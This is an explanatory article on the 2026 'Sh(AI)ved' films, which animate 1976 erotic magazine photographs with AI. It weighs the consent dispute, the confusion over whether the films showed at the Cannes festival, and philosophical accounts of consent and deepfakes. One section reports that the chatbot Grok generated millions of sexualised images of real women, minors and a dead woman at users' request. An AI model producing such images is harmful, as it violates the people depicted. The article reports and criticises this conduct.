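# The "Sh(AI)ved" films: erotic photographs from 1976 animated with AI, and the dispute over consent

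## The films and how the dispute began

"Sh(AI)ved" is a collection of short erotic films that the Norwegian company Multiformat made from photographs in a 1976 magazine, using generative AI to make the people in them move and speak. The streaming service Cultpix released it in May 2026, during the Cannes Film Festival. Within about a day, people on social media were objecting that the models had never agreed to appear in such films. Cultpix answered that the models were paid performers who had consented. Both statements could be true, because posing for a magazine is different from appearing in a film. The dispute is over whether consent to the photographs extends to the films.

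### The companies

Thomas Meier of Multiformat developed the films. The press coverage has almost nothing else on him or on his company.

Cultpix opened on 7 April 2021 as a subscription service for genre films from before 1990, including horror, science fiction and erotica. In its launch statement, which appears in Celluloid Junkie's *Cultpix Launched First Global Streaming Service for Classic Cult Films* (2021), Cultpix promised more than 400 titles and named two co-founders, Patrick von Sychowski and Rickard Gramfors. Gramfors is now chief executive and has explained "Sh(AI)ved" to the press. The collection is unusual in a catalogue of old films because only its source photographs are old.

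Cultpix belongs to Klubb Super 8, a Stockholm group that has collected and released Swedish exploitation films (low-budget productions that sold on sex, violence or scandal) for more than twenty years. On its shop page *Klubb Super 8*, Vinegar Syndrome describes the group as a research group, archive, film club and distributor, with Cultpix as its subsidiary. Some coverage wrongly treats Klubb Super 8 as the disc-selling arm of Cultpix. The streaming release and the planned discs come from the same group. Multiformat is a separate company, and nobody has published the terms between it and Klubb Super 8.

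### From announcement to backlash

The earliest dated account is *AI restores 1970s erotic photo, spreads into film at Cannes*, a wire story of 19 May from the Indian news agency UNI. UNI reported that Meier had turned the magazine spreads into full-motion video with colour, synchronised sound, dialogue and voice-over. Blu-ray and VHS releases from Klubb Super 8 would follow, including a limited VHS edition. Gramfors said the company wanted a discussion about attitudes to images half a century old. UNI also reported that the announcement coincided with a festival screening of a restored print of Ken Russell's *The Devils*, which had met opposition from censors on its first release.

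The collection was streaming by 20 May, according to *AI-Generated Vintage Erotica Makes Its Cannes Debut*, Ali Khan's (2026) article for the entertainment site Nerdbot. This early coverage was mild. Khan thought the project was an interesting experiment and liked the idea of the VHS tape. A longer IBTimes UK piece, *Shocking Adult Material Now May Look Innocent Today*, called the ethics murky but devoted more space to the project, Cultpix and that year's festival.

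The anger began on social media. One user wrote on X that simulating porn of people who had not consented was a "vile, horrific crime". The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 02:11 UTC on 20 May, the evening of 19 May in North America. On Bluesky, another user pointed out that some of the models had probably died. Cultpix's official account then argued with its critics in replies on X, where the company said the performers had consented.

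On 24 May, the day after the festival closed, Landymore (2026) covered these exchanges for the technology site Futurism in *Fury Explodes at Short Films Using AI to Make Erotica of Women*, describing an uproar and siding with the critics. An undated piece in the culture magazine Far Out, *The Cannes Film Festival unveiled new AI-generated porn from the 1970s*, was just as hostile and called the people in the films "apparently unconsenting subjects".

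Nobody measured the size of the uproar. Landymore quoted two posts by critics, one from each platform, and gave no count of posts, views, complaints or cancelled subscriptions. Two posts and two hostile articles are enough to establish that some people objected strongly over consent, but not how widely the public shared their objection.

The coverage also relies on fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. UNI, IBTimes UK, Far Out and Landymore all credit the same report in the trade paper *Variety*, and Ali Khan used the same remarks by Gramfors. Where these writers agree on how Meier made the films, they are mostly repeating one account from the people releasing the films. The main addition in any of the articles is the exchanges on X and Bluesky.

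Since then, no report has surfaced of Cultpix withdrawing the films or Klubb Super 8 putting the discs on sale, or of any statement from a model, an heir, the magazine's publisher or a public authority. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because models now in their seventies may never have heard that the films exist, and a small label can release a VHS tape without press coverage.

### In Cannes, outside the festival

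Landymore wrote that the films premiered in Cannes but not at the film festival, and UNI and IBTimes UK both placed the premiere "on the sidelines". Ali Khan, however, wrote that they made their debut "at the Cannes Film Festival", and Far Out blamed the festival for giving them a platform. These two accounts probably led some readers to believe that the festival had chosen the films.

The festival's rules also suggest that the films were not in its short film competition. Festival de Cannes' *Short films In Competition* (2026) gives the festival sole discretion over the shorts in its Official Selection, sets 2 March as the deadline for entries, and excludes any short that has already been on the internet. "Sh(AI)ved" was on a worldwide streaming service before the festival ended. Those rules govern the short film competition, but the Official Selection also has strands for restored prints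 and special screenings, according to the catalogue, Festival de Cannes' *79. Festival International du Film de Cannes* (2026). Neither Ali Khan nor Far Out said the films were in any part of the Official Selection.

What did happen in the town is less clear. None of these writers named a cinema, a day or an audience. Landymore wrote that the films "premiered", while UNI used "unveiled" and, further down, "announcement". There may have been a screening, or little more than a press notice and a link.

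Cultpix had other reasons to be in Cannes. It goes there to sign distribution deals, and notes for its podcast, Cultpix Radio, mention an annual cocktail party. In 2026 it also planned to launch a Blu-ray label there with four restored films from Hungary, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and Estonia, according to a *Variety* report that the forum user eerik copied out in *Cultpix*. The company most likely added "Sh(AI)ved" to a business trip it was making anyway, though no one has confirmed this.

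A better-documented case from the same week shows how a film screened in the town of Cannes can be reported as a festival film. The San Francisco start-up Higgsfield AI used AI to generate all of "Hell Grind", a 95-minute action film about street thieves and demons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the film was "debuting at the Cannes Film Festival Thursday". Futurism could not find it on the official schedule and asked the organisers. Landymore's *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong* reports a spokesperson's reply that the film was not in the official programme and that third parties had presented it at an industry event. A director who challenged Higgsfield online identified the venue as the Cinéma Olympia, an ordinary cinema in the town.

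Higgsfield then said that it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, the trade market that runs alongside the festival and has a business relationship with it. Sellers pay for their screenings at the market, and by Landymore's account it has no meaningful selection process, so a screening there does not show that a festival programmer watched or liked the film.

By then other outlets were repeating the claim. In *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film*, the trade site No Film School printed the promoters' line that the film was "now screening at the Cannes Film Festival". On 22 May the Indian news agency ANI sent out *AI Film 'Hell Grind' premieres at Cannes Film Festival 2026* (2026), which relied on the gossip column Page Six, which in turn relied on the *Journal*. The A.V. Club and Ruimy (2026), in *'Hell Grind'*, corrected the story, but the *Journal* had not changed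 its article when Landymore wrote.

In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, the critic John Bleasdale, who received an emailed invitation to the "Hell Grind" premiere, regards this as an old publicist's trick. Publicists hold an event in Cannes during the festival, announce that their film "debuted at Cannes", and hope that nobody checks. The trick works because "Cannes" can mean either the town or the festival. In 2026 an AI film at the festival also sounded plausible because AI was widely discussed there (Newsday, 2026).

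The comparison is limited because Higgsfield's promoters explicitly claimed the festival's name, while none of the statements that reporters quoted from Cultpix or Multiformat about "Sh(AI)ved" does so. The mistake may have started with writers who shortened "on the sidelines of the festival" to "at the festival". Cultpix does know the difference between the festival and the market. In podcast notes from an earlier year, it wrote that its hosts were at the Cannes Film Festival and added in brackets that this was "technically" the market.

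The correction bears on the dispute because a festival that selects a film has looked at it, and Cannes requires whoever submits a short to guarantee the rights needed to screen it. There is no sign that "Sh(AI)ved" went through such a check, or that anyone outside the companies asked to see the paperwork.

### The terms of the argument

The source photographs are the magazine pictures Multiformat worked from. Image-to-video generation uses an AI model to turn a still into a moving clip. The user supplies the picture and usually a text instruction, and the model produces frames in which the scene moves. The clip keeps the likeness of the person in the picture, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice.

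A model release is a signed agreement in which a person pictured permits stated uses of the photographs. Consent is broader than a release and harder to establish, because a model can agree without signing anything, or sign a form that permits more than she had in mind.

Cultpix and its critics disagree about the scope of consent, meaning which acts a given consent permits. If a woman agreed in 1976 to pose for a spread in one issue of a magazine, she agreed to be photographed and to have the photographs printed in that issue. The fact that she consented does not settle whether she also agreed to a reprint, a poster, or a film in which she moves and speaks a script.

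Two other terms, "deepfake" and "non-consensual intimate imagery", imply wrongdoing, and writers often confuse them. A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or a computer. An actress who licenses her face for a synthetic sex scene appears in a deepfake she consented to, while a private nude photograph that a woman's former partner posts online without her consent is non-consensual intimate imagery even though no AI was used.

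The two overlap in deepfake pornography in the usual sense, which has become very easy to make. One photograph and five minutes are enough to put a face into a fake sexual video, according to *Turning deepfake porn into a design challenge* (2025), an article from the Swedish technical university KTH about two researchers who study the problem. The typical victim never posed for anything sexual, but the people in the 1976 photographs did, so calling the films deepfake pornography does not settle the dispute over consent.

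Contracts and statutes have a more neutral expression, digital replica, for a computer-made performance in a real person's likeness.

### What nobody has reported

The public record lacks much of the information needed to settle the dispute. No reporter has named the magazine or the country it came from, though the country bears on which law governed the original shoot. The magazine may have been Scandinavian, since Multiformat is Norwegian and Cultpix is Swedish, but this is a guess. No one has said who owns the photographs today or whether Multiformat has a licence to use them. Even a valid licence from the owner would not establish what the models had agreed to.

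The coverage omits the number of films, their running time, and the names of the AI tools used. Without the running time, it is hard to judge how much movement and speech Multiformat had to add to each picture.

The least information is available about the people in the pictures. No one has published their names or how many there were, or established whether any of them is alive. Landymore asked in his article whether anyone had contacted the women, but he printed no answer and did not mention putting the question to the company. In the replies he quoted, Cultpix referred to payment and consent but did not mention a signed release or any later contact with the models.

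Landymore's headline and question are only about women. The image above the article, a still Cultpix had posted on X, shows two women and two men close together, all smiling at something below the frame.

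## The makers' case for the films

Cultpix has defended "Sh(AI)ved" twice. Gramfors's launch statement is about history and taste, and the company's later replies on X are mainly about consent. Both are only a few sentences long, so readers have to infer much of the reasoning behind them.

UNI published the fullest version of Gramfors's statement. He said that material people once found shocking "now seems remarkably innocent by today's standards", and that the films explore "how our attitudes to the human body and sexuality have evolved". Landymore quoted a reply from the company on X: "These were paid [performers] who consented to have their hanky panky recorded" (the bracketed word is Landymore's). Of its own part, the company said, "We added motion and sound." In another post, it called the collection an experiment and said it wanted to know what people thought, "positive and negative".

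### Paid performers in a published magazine

The reply about payment rests on a reasonable point. According to Cultpix, the models chose to pose for a sexual magazine and accepted payment, and the publisher sold the pictures to strangers. The models had no control over who bought a copy, how long the buyer kept it or who else saw it, so their nudity was public from the day the issue went on sale.

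An app that undresses a woman in a holiday photograph, by contrast, gives strangers the impression of seeing a body she has kept private, and people who know her may think she posed for the picture. Landymore and Far Out both compared "Sh(AI)ved" to the use of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make such images, but on privacy the comparison is poor. Apart from whatever the AI filled in, the films show only what a buyer of the magazine could see in 1976.

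Cultpix could also point out that it already streams a great deal of old erotica without an uproar. Ali Khan noted that it has long run a strand of vintage erotica with specialist rights holders, among them the American label Something Weird Video. In 2025 it opened a second channel for that label's catalogue of about 1,000 titles. In *Something Weird Channel, Cannes, Price Cut and more*, the pseudonymous hosts of its podcast, Nudo and Smut Peddler, guessed that some 350 of these were compilations of women walking about naked. Probably no one went back to all those women for permission. A critic who accepts the reissues but rejects "Sh(AI)ved" has to explain what the AI changes. It is also somewhat presumptuous to call the models victims before any of them has spoken, since a woman who remembers the work fondly might find the films funny.

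Unlike a reissue of the original photographs, an AI-animated clip shows the woman who posed doing and saying things she never did or said. She can object to that even if she does not mind people seeing her naked. If earlier publication settled the question of consent, anyone who had ever posed nude would have no say over any sexual scene a computer could build from the picture. Cultpix has not claimed this, but it has not said where it would draw the line.

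Part of today's porn industry does treat the use of AI as a separate matter of consent. The site Lustery now promises performers in their contracts that it will not use AI to create additional content without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers*. Nobody could have offered a model that clause in 1976, and Cultpix has not produced the paperwork that would show what she did agree to.

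In the same podcast episode, Nudo and Smut Peddler said they wanted to post photographs a subscriber had taken of himself in a Cultpix T-shirt at Bronson Canyon, a filming location near Los Angeles. They planned to cover his face first because they did not want to "out" any of their members. The cases differ because the models' faces were already in print. But few people will ever come across a face in a fifty-year-old magazine, and a worldwide streaming service makes it much easier to find.

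Marilyn Jess, who starred in at least three of the French erotic films that Cultpix was then streaming, had sent one of the hosts a friend request, and the hosts hoped to interview her. Some performers of that generation can therefore still be reached, although the magazine models would take more work to find because they probably didn't have well-known screen names, as Jess did. A statement from even one model that she was happy with the Sh(AI)ved films would have helped Cultpix more than anything it wrote on X.

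### Motion, sound and an earlier case

The makers' statement "We added motion and sound" is best read as a comparison with restoration. The people, poses and rooms came from the source photographs, and the AI supplied what a stills camera could not record. Viewers of a colourised film know the colour is new and do not usually think the colourist has wronged the cast. The comparison weakens the more the AI had to invent, and UNI's list of additions includes dialogue. If the creators were offering reinterpretation and not preservation, as IBTimes UK reported, they were claiming more than a restorer would.

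AI restoration of erotica has a precedent in "Remastured", a set of 20 erotic scenes from the 1890s to the 1940s that Pornhub colourised with AI and released on 19 May 2021. Pornhub made it with an advertising agency, Officer & Gentleman, and a creative studio, Espadaysantacruz. The launch text, LBBOnline's *Pornhub Remasters Century-old Erotic Films for a Modern Audience* (2021), describes the method. Colourising software learns from examples which colours usually go with which objects. The standard models had learned from nearly a million images without nudity, so they coloured naked bodies badly. The team therefore trained its own model on 100,000 adult images from Pornhub. It also added frames to make the movement less jerky. Pornhub said the films could teach people how sex had been portrayed on screen over a century, a historical purpose much like Gramfors's.

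Input's *Pornhub 'remastured' vintage porn films using AI colorizing technology* was amused and mostly friendly in tone. It warned that the colours were guesses, since nobody knows the real ones, and suggested treating the results as adaptations. It also recalled that a 2020 *New York Times* article had accused Pornhub of profiting from non-consensual videos and videos of minors, after which Mastercard and Visa stopped processing its payments. Input did not object on behalf of the people in the old films.

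This gives Cultpix some support. Pornhub had used AI on sexual images of real people who could not have foreseen it, and a technology site treated the result as a curiosity. But one article is thin evidence of public opinion, and the two projects differ in important ways. The performers in "Remastured" really made the movements the viewer sees, and the new frames fill tiny gaps between recorded ones. Almost all of them must also have died by 2021, when an adult from the latest scenes would have been about ninety, whereas many of the 1976 models could still be alive.

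The training images for "Remastured" raised a separate consent problem. The launch text does not mention asking the people in those 100,000 pictures for permission. The law professor Elaine Craig has since cited a finding by Canada's Privacy Commissioner that Pornhub failed to ensure meaningful consent from everyone in its uploaded videos (Craig (2025), in *Porn companies must take strong action to protect privacy*). Some of the training images may therefore have shown people who had never agreed to be on the site, though nobody has established that any did.

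### Old erotica as history

Gramfors's historical argument is better than his critics allowed, because archives collect old pornography and scholars study it. The University of Toronto has taken in 1,500 films on 8mm and 16mm, including hundreds of stag films (short, anonymous sex films made for private showings) and reels from coin-operated peepshows. The university is preparing them for use by scholars and the public, according to its *Interview with Albert Steg about the Small-Gauge Erotic Film Collection*. In London, the archivist Stefan Dickers has built a large collection on kink and queer sexuality at the Bishopsgate Institute.

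Sweden has a particular history with the subject. UNI reported that the Swedish Film Institute's cinema in Stockholm had hosted "Svenska Synden" ("the Swedish sin"), a retrospective on how the country's relaxed treatment of nudity on film became famous and alarmed censors abroad. The institute's *Cinemateket* page gives a broader theme for spring 2026, the depiction of Sweden in films since the birth of cinema, and the retrospective would fit within it.

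Cultpix also has some standing among film institutions, and its interest in film history evidently goes beyond this one release. Its partners at launch included the British Film Institute and the American Genre Film Archive, according to Celluloid Junkie, and its planned Blu-ray label is a joint project with four national film institutes.

None of this explains why telling this history required AI. Far Out saw the films as a publicity stunt and an attempt to pass AI off as something like archival work. It pointed out that plenty of real pornography survives from the 1970s, and asked why anyone curious about the period's attitudes should not simply watch "Deep Throat" or "The Opening of Misty Beethoven". The question is especially awkward for Cultpix, which has real pornography from the period in its catalogue. On the podcast, Nudo and Smut Peddler praised the French films of the 1970s for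 their 35mm photography and attractive sets, and said the copies were beautifully restored.

Feature films are a poor guide to magazines, as Cultpix might point out, because magazines had different buyers and different rules. But the magazine whose photographs Meier animated also survives, so Cultpix could have shown the spreads as the publisher printed them.

Animation can also destroy evidence contained in the original photographs. 1854 Photography's *Bishopsgate Institute keeps it kinky* (2026) describes magazine pictures in which all the men have incongruously flaccid penises because the publishers had to stay within obscenity law. A historian can see in such a photograph the limit the law imposed. If someone animates it with a present-day AI model, nothing keeps the result within that limit, and a viewer cannot tell which parts of the behaviour date from the period.

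### Innocent by whose standards

Gramfors is probably right that the pictures look mild today. IBTimes UK also thought much of the material would seem tame compared with what is now online. His claim that they were once shocking is harder to check without the name of the magazine. If the magazine came from Denmark, which legalised pornography in 1969, or Sweden, which did so in 1971, it was an ordinary legal product. "Innocent" also fits poorly with the company's own phrase "hanky panky", which suggests that the models did more than pose undressed.

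The larger difficulty is that people were objecting over consent rather than explicitness, and could have made the same objection to a film of a kiss. People can become more relaxed about nudity and stricter about consent over the same fifty years. Gramfors spoke only about the change in attitudes to nudity, while the anger in May 2026 came from stricter attitudes to consent.

### The films as an experiment

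Calling the project an experiment implies that the reaction was part of its purpose. Ali Khan accepted this and called the collection "a cultural conversation dressed up in retro aesthetics". By that measure the project succeeded, since people did argue about old images and new technology. But they argued about consent and AI, and hardly at all about Gramfors's subject, the human body in 1976. The coverage contains no mention of anything that might have drawn their attention to it, such as an essay or the original pictures beside the clips.

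An experiment is also easier to defend when the person running it bears the risk. The Swedish artist Arvida Byström used an AI "nudifying" app to make nudes of herself and sent them to paying customers. SSENSE's *Selfies, Artificial Intelligence, and Porn* recounts that sex workers criticised her because their labour had been appropriated without payment for the models behind such apps. SSENSE defended her, arguing that provocative art should show people their own complicity. Cultpix could make the same argument, but unlike Byström, the makers of "Sh(AI)ved" used other people's likenesses.

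Aurélie Petit, a film scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, has done something closer to what Gramfors described. Her subject was "Black Pudding", a sexual cartoon that Nancy Edell made in 1969 while studying in Bristol. It is the first known pornographic animation by a woman, and no copy is available today. In a paper published in December 2025, Petit explains how she used AI porn generators to speculate about what the cartoon might have looked like.

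Petit worked from eleven written descriptions of the film, nine in publications from 1972 to 2002 and the others from the British Film Institute and a wiki about lost media. One critic described a giant vagina belching out surreal creatures, and several compared the film to Hieronymus Bosch. Petit wrote a standard prompt from these accounts, added a quotation from one source each time, and gave the prompts to three generators: Unstable Diffusion, Civitai and Promptchan. The generators produced 90 images.

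Petit learned more from the images about the generators than about Edell. The sites advertise unlimited creativity, but she was repeatedly limited by the cost of credits, the available styles, the content rules and the contents of the training data. The images mostly showed white skin and uniform body types. Every woman that Unstable Diffusion produced was pale and fitted what Petit calls outdated Western standards of beauty, although her prompts had been fairly neutral.

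That is a warning for anyone who hopes to study old attitudes with a new model, because the model will fill gaps with its own defaults. In "Sh(AI)ved", the warning applies more to the movement and speech, which no still photograph contains, than to the faces and bodies, which the photographs fixed from the start.

Petit's project is a weak precedent for Cultpix's use of people's likenesses. She was imagining a cartoon and did not start from photographs of real people. Real people were involved only through the generators' training data, and she considers that a problem. She writes that adult performers are among those harmed when others use their work without consent. She also says she never meant to recreate "Black Pudding", because that would have raised its own ethical and legal concerns.

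## The critics' case against the films

The critics, like Cultpix, made their case briefly. The user on X who called the films a crime objected to simulating porn of people "who didn't consent to you". The Bluesky user accused the makers of reviving dead women for "nonconsensual porn". Landymore complained that the makers seemed barely to have considered consent.

Some of the complaints are stronger than others. The remark about the dead is probably right, since an adult who posed in 1976 is now at least in her late sixties, but the likelihood depends on how many people the photographs show. The complaint that nobody asked the models is an inference from Cultpix's silence on the point. Landymore went too far in writing that the films show people in sexual poses "without their permission", because by Cultpix's account the models did permit the poses.

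The odd phrase "consent to you" makes a better point than its writer may have intended, because people give consent to someone in particular. The models gave theirs to a photographer or a publisher in 1976, when neither Multiformat nor Cultpix existed. Anyone who relies on that consent today has to explain both how it passed to a new company and how it came to cover a new kind of film.

### Why the reaction was so sharp

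Less than five months earlier, people had made the same complaint about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A new editing feature let users alter pictures of real people with instructions such as "put her in a bikini" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

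Far Out cited a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that researches online abuse, which estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and early January, and used an AI tool that flagged 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to the full number, that gives 3,002,712, the total in a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

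With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the three million is only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualized image affects the figure much more. The CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as pictures showing sexual positions or fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out that the CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from people Grok had invented. Far Out gave the figure right after a sentence about nude images of real women and children, but the three million also includes pictures of people in bikinis and of people who don't exist.

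Other counts support the general picture. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

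The most direct evidence on consent comes from about 500 posts that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. Such a small sample may not be typical of millions, but it suggests that real people made up a large part of the total.

Sexual deepfakes had existed for years, but nobody had made them so publicly or in such numbers. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok's subjects also included the dead. Indicator reported that Grok had edited a bikini onto the corpse of Renée Good, whom an American immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened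 investigations, and in mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

By May, readers already knew of AI being used to make sexual pictures of women without asking them. Landymore and Far Out both connected the films to the Grok episode. Neither of the posts that Landymore quoted mentions Grok, so it is an inference that the episode sharpened the reaction. It is a good inference, because Pornhub's AI-colourised films had drawn amusement in 2021, and since then a great many people had learned that someone could use AI to make a sexual image from a photograph of them.

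### Does the old consent reach the new films?

The critics' best argument is that the consent the models gave in 1976 does not cover the films, because consent permits particular acts, and posing for a still photograph is a different act from performing a scene and speaking lines. Nobody in 1976, they add, could have foreseen films like these. The argument does not depend on the models having been victims in 1976.

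Few people would dispute that consent permits particular acts. In the encyclopaedia article *Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty describes consent as releasing other people from duties, and a person can release someone from one duty but not from others. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a host who lends a friend her summer house but may not have agreed to the friend's dog. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) describes a couple who have sex in an Airbnb and have consented to the sex, but not to the hidden camera that films it.

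However, consent can be both definite and very broad, as when a model tells the photographer to do whatever he likes with the pictures. The premise does not establish how much these models permitted.

The claim about posing and performing needs rewording, because the models performed nothing in 2026. Multiformat gave them invented movements and words, and that was the act that needed permission. Cultpix could reply that erotic photographs were always partly fiction, since a photographer told the models how to stand and a magazine might print an invented name and story beside the picture. If this magazine did that, its models had already tolerated some fiction about themselves.

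But a reader can tell the caption from the photograph, whereas in a film with synchronised sound the woman herself seems to speak the invented words. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, quotes testimony from Kate, whose face someone had put into a sex video. Kate said that an altered photograph is static and can be an obvious fake, but "when it's your own face reacting and moving, there's this panic". Her video was a face swap, so she also had to contend with someone else's body.

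404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, an article about small AI changes to real pictures, offers a closer comparison for the phrase "we added motion and sound". Someone used AI to alter a photograph of the actor Xochitl Gomez smiling over her shoulder in a car park so that she appeared to bend over. The result contained no nudity, and the place and the person were real, but Gomez still objected publicly. A person can reasonably object to a change of posture, and the "Sh(AI)ved" films changed more than that.

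Foresight is the weakest part of the critics' argument, because ignorance of the future does not generally make consent invalid. Nobody in 1976 foresaw streaming either, yet few people think that a performer's consent to a film lapsed when the film went online. If every unforeseen technology cancelled old consent, archives could put hardly anything on the internet. Under the minimal standard in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person needs to understand that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is being asked to permit, but she does not need to foresee every consequence.

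The last of those conditions still helps the critics. It requires the two sides to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. A model and a photographer could both have understood that the publisher might sell the pictures again. They could hardly have shared an understanding about a machine that would make her talk, unless they had agreed to something as broad as every use in every medium, known or unknown. The newness of the technology matters less than the fact that it allowed a kind of depiction they had no occasion to discuss.

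### Who has to show what

Whether the consent given in 1976 covers the films also depends on what determines the scope of consent, the subject of Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*. An obvious answer is the person's intention, so that she permits an act if and only if she intends to release the other person from the duty not to do it. That rule would favor the critics, because no model in 1976 can have specifically intended to permit an AI film, though she might have intended to permit anything at all. A variant also requires the other person to understand her intention correctly.

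Dougherty rejects both versions, because people can permit things they did not have in mind. Woodard gives the example of a host who says "Please, bring your dog!" while wrongly believing that her friend owns a golden retriever. The friend may still bring her Labrador, because what the host said outweighs what she pictured. This helps Cultpix if a broad release exists, because a model who signed away all uses while thinking only of the next issue would be in much the same position as the host.

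Dougherty bases the scope of consent on evidence of the giver's intention rather than the intention itself. Ichikawa (2022) quotes this rule, the Due Diligence Principle, in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. For an act to fall within the scope of consent, the giver must have consented and not since withdrawn that consent. The reliable evidence available to the recipient must also sufficiently support the interpretation that the giver meant the consent to apply to the recipient's doing that act, and so must the evidence the recipient would have after making all the enquiries they ought to make. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

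The only evidence Cultpix has offered in public is that the models were paid performers who consented. That supports permission to take and print the pictures, but not the interpretation that a woman meant to let a stranger give her a voice and a script fifty years later. A broadly worded release might support that interpretation, and a letter from the woman herself certainly would. Proper enquiries would have meant looking for both. On Dougherty's account, whether anyone asked is therefore part of the question of consent, not just a matter of good manners. The answer could change if Multiformat holds paperwork that it has not shown.

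Ichikawa thinks this view confuses whether someone consented with whether others have good evidence that they did. Suppose a neighbour asks to use your garden for a gathering and you say yes, but a passing train drowns out your answer. For Dougherty, the gathering falls outside your consent because the neighbour has too little evidence of it. For Ichikawa, you did consent, and a neighbour who goes ahead without checking is reckless about your rights but does not violate them. Likewise, if a model really had agreed to any use of her photographs, filmmakers who did not check would have been careless about her rights without violating them. Ichikawa's view seems more natural, since what a woman agreed to in 1976 should not depend on how well someone searched the files in 2026.

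Woodard worries that the principle is very demanding and does little to settle real disputes, because the two sides will often disagree about what counts as a reasonable interpretation. That is largely what happened here. Cultpix treats payment for sexual photographs as a sign of general willingness, while the critics treat it as payment for the photographs only. The critics' reading is more plausible, because people who accept payment for one job do not usually agree to the next one by doing so. Their argument does not prove that the models refused or would have refused, but the makers still need to give a reason to believe that the consent extended to films, and they have not given one.

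### Deepfakes of people who had already posed

Most philosophical writing on deepfake pornography concerns people who never took part in anything sexual. The main accounts differ in what they imply for someone who did.

De Ruiter argues that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She does not think deepfakes are wrong in themselves, and discusses synthetic voices for people who have lost their own to illness and a Florida museum where a simulated Salvador Dalí greets visitors. For her, the wrong peculiar to deepfakes is the violation of what she calls a right to digital self-representation. Kant's rule against using people merely as means explains part of this wrong, since the maker overrides someone's will. De Ruiter adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people do not just have bodies but are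 bodies. Others know a person by their face and voice, which is why victims find it so hard to dissociate themselves from a film they know is false.

A woman who posed nude therefore keeps her right, but the films violate it only if she would object to them. Two models in the same photograph could have different claims. De Ruiter also tolerates some deepfakes made without actual consent, provided the person's disapproval is not known, foreseeable or probable. This is Cultpix's most promising defence in any of these accounts, because someone who posed for a sexual magazine is probably less likely to mind than a stranger whose holiday pictures have been altered. Her reaction would still depend on what the film shows her doing and saying. For models who have died, de Ruiter would have the makers ask the next of kin.

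Benn takes a stricter view, arguing that making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent, separate from any consent to the sexual act, and that distributing the image requires further consent. An image can be "of" a person because others can identify her in it, or because it derives from a photograph for which she was physically present. The second connection matters for the 1976 models because few viewers could recognise them after fifty years, but every film derives from a photograph of a real person.

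Much of Benn's argument concerns innocent photographs that someone turns into pornography. That part has little force here unless the AI made the source photographs more explicit, because they were already erotic. Her suggestion that nobody can write a "blank cheque" for sexual images still applies, though she makes it cautiously, in reply to the objection that people sign away their pictures whenever they accept a website's terms. If she is right, even a release that permitted every possible use would not have given the makers moral permission for these films. Dougherty's principle seems to allow that such a release could, since a sufficiently clear and general permission would be good evidence of what the model meant. Benn's rule also raises a problem for critics, because if applied strictly it would condemn many ordinary reissues of old erotica, which the performers never separately approved.

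Benn denies that there is a sharp line between photographs and doctored images, noting that Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Cultpix might use this point to argue that an animated photograph is still in some sense the photograph, so perhaps consent to the photograph covers the animation. But Benn claims only that doctoring cannot remove the need for consent. Permission for one version need not extend to every other version. A sitter who accepted a slimmer waist, for example, had not thereby accepted a different body.

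The women in the photographs may never learn of the films, which makes it harder to say what they have lost. *Deepfakes at face value* argues that deepfakes can be wrong even when they do no harm, because they subvert a person's authority over how her image may be used. A woman who poses for a magazine exercises that authority and does not necessarily give it up. Other work on deepfakes fits these films less well. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), for example, is partly about "frankenporn", which combines parts of different women into one pliable character, whereas the "Sh(AI)ved" films started from photographs of women with their own faces and bodies.

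Carl Öhman, whom both Benn and de Ruiter cite, described a puzzle he called the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent, but see nothing wrong in a sexual fantasy about the same person. If nobody except the maker can ever see the deepfake, and the person will never find out about it, it seems to do no more harm than the fantasy, yet most people would still condemn it. Öhman answers that a single deepfake, considered in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy. He argues that the wrong lies in deepfake pornography as a social practice, in which mostly men make and watch images of women who have not agreed, and which helps to degrade women as a group.

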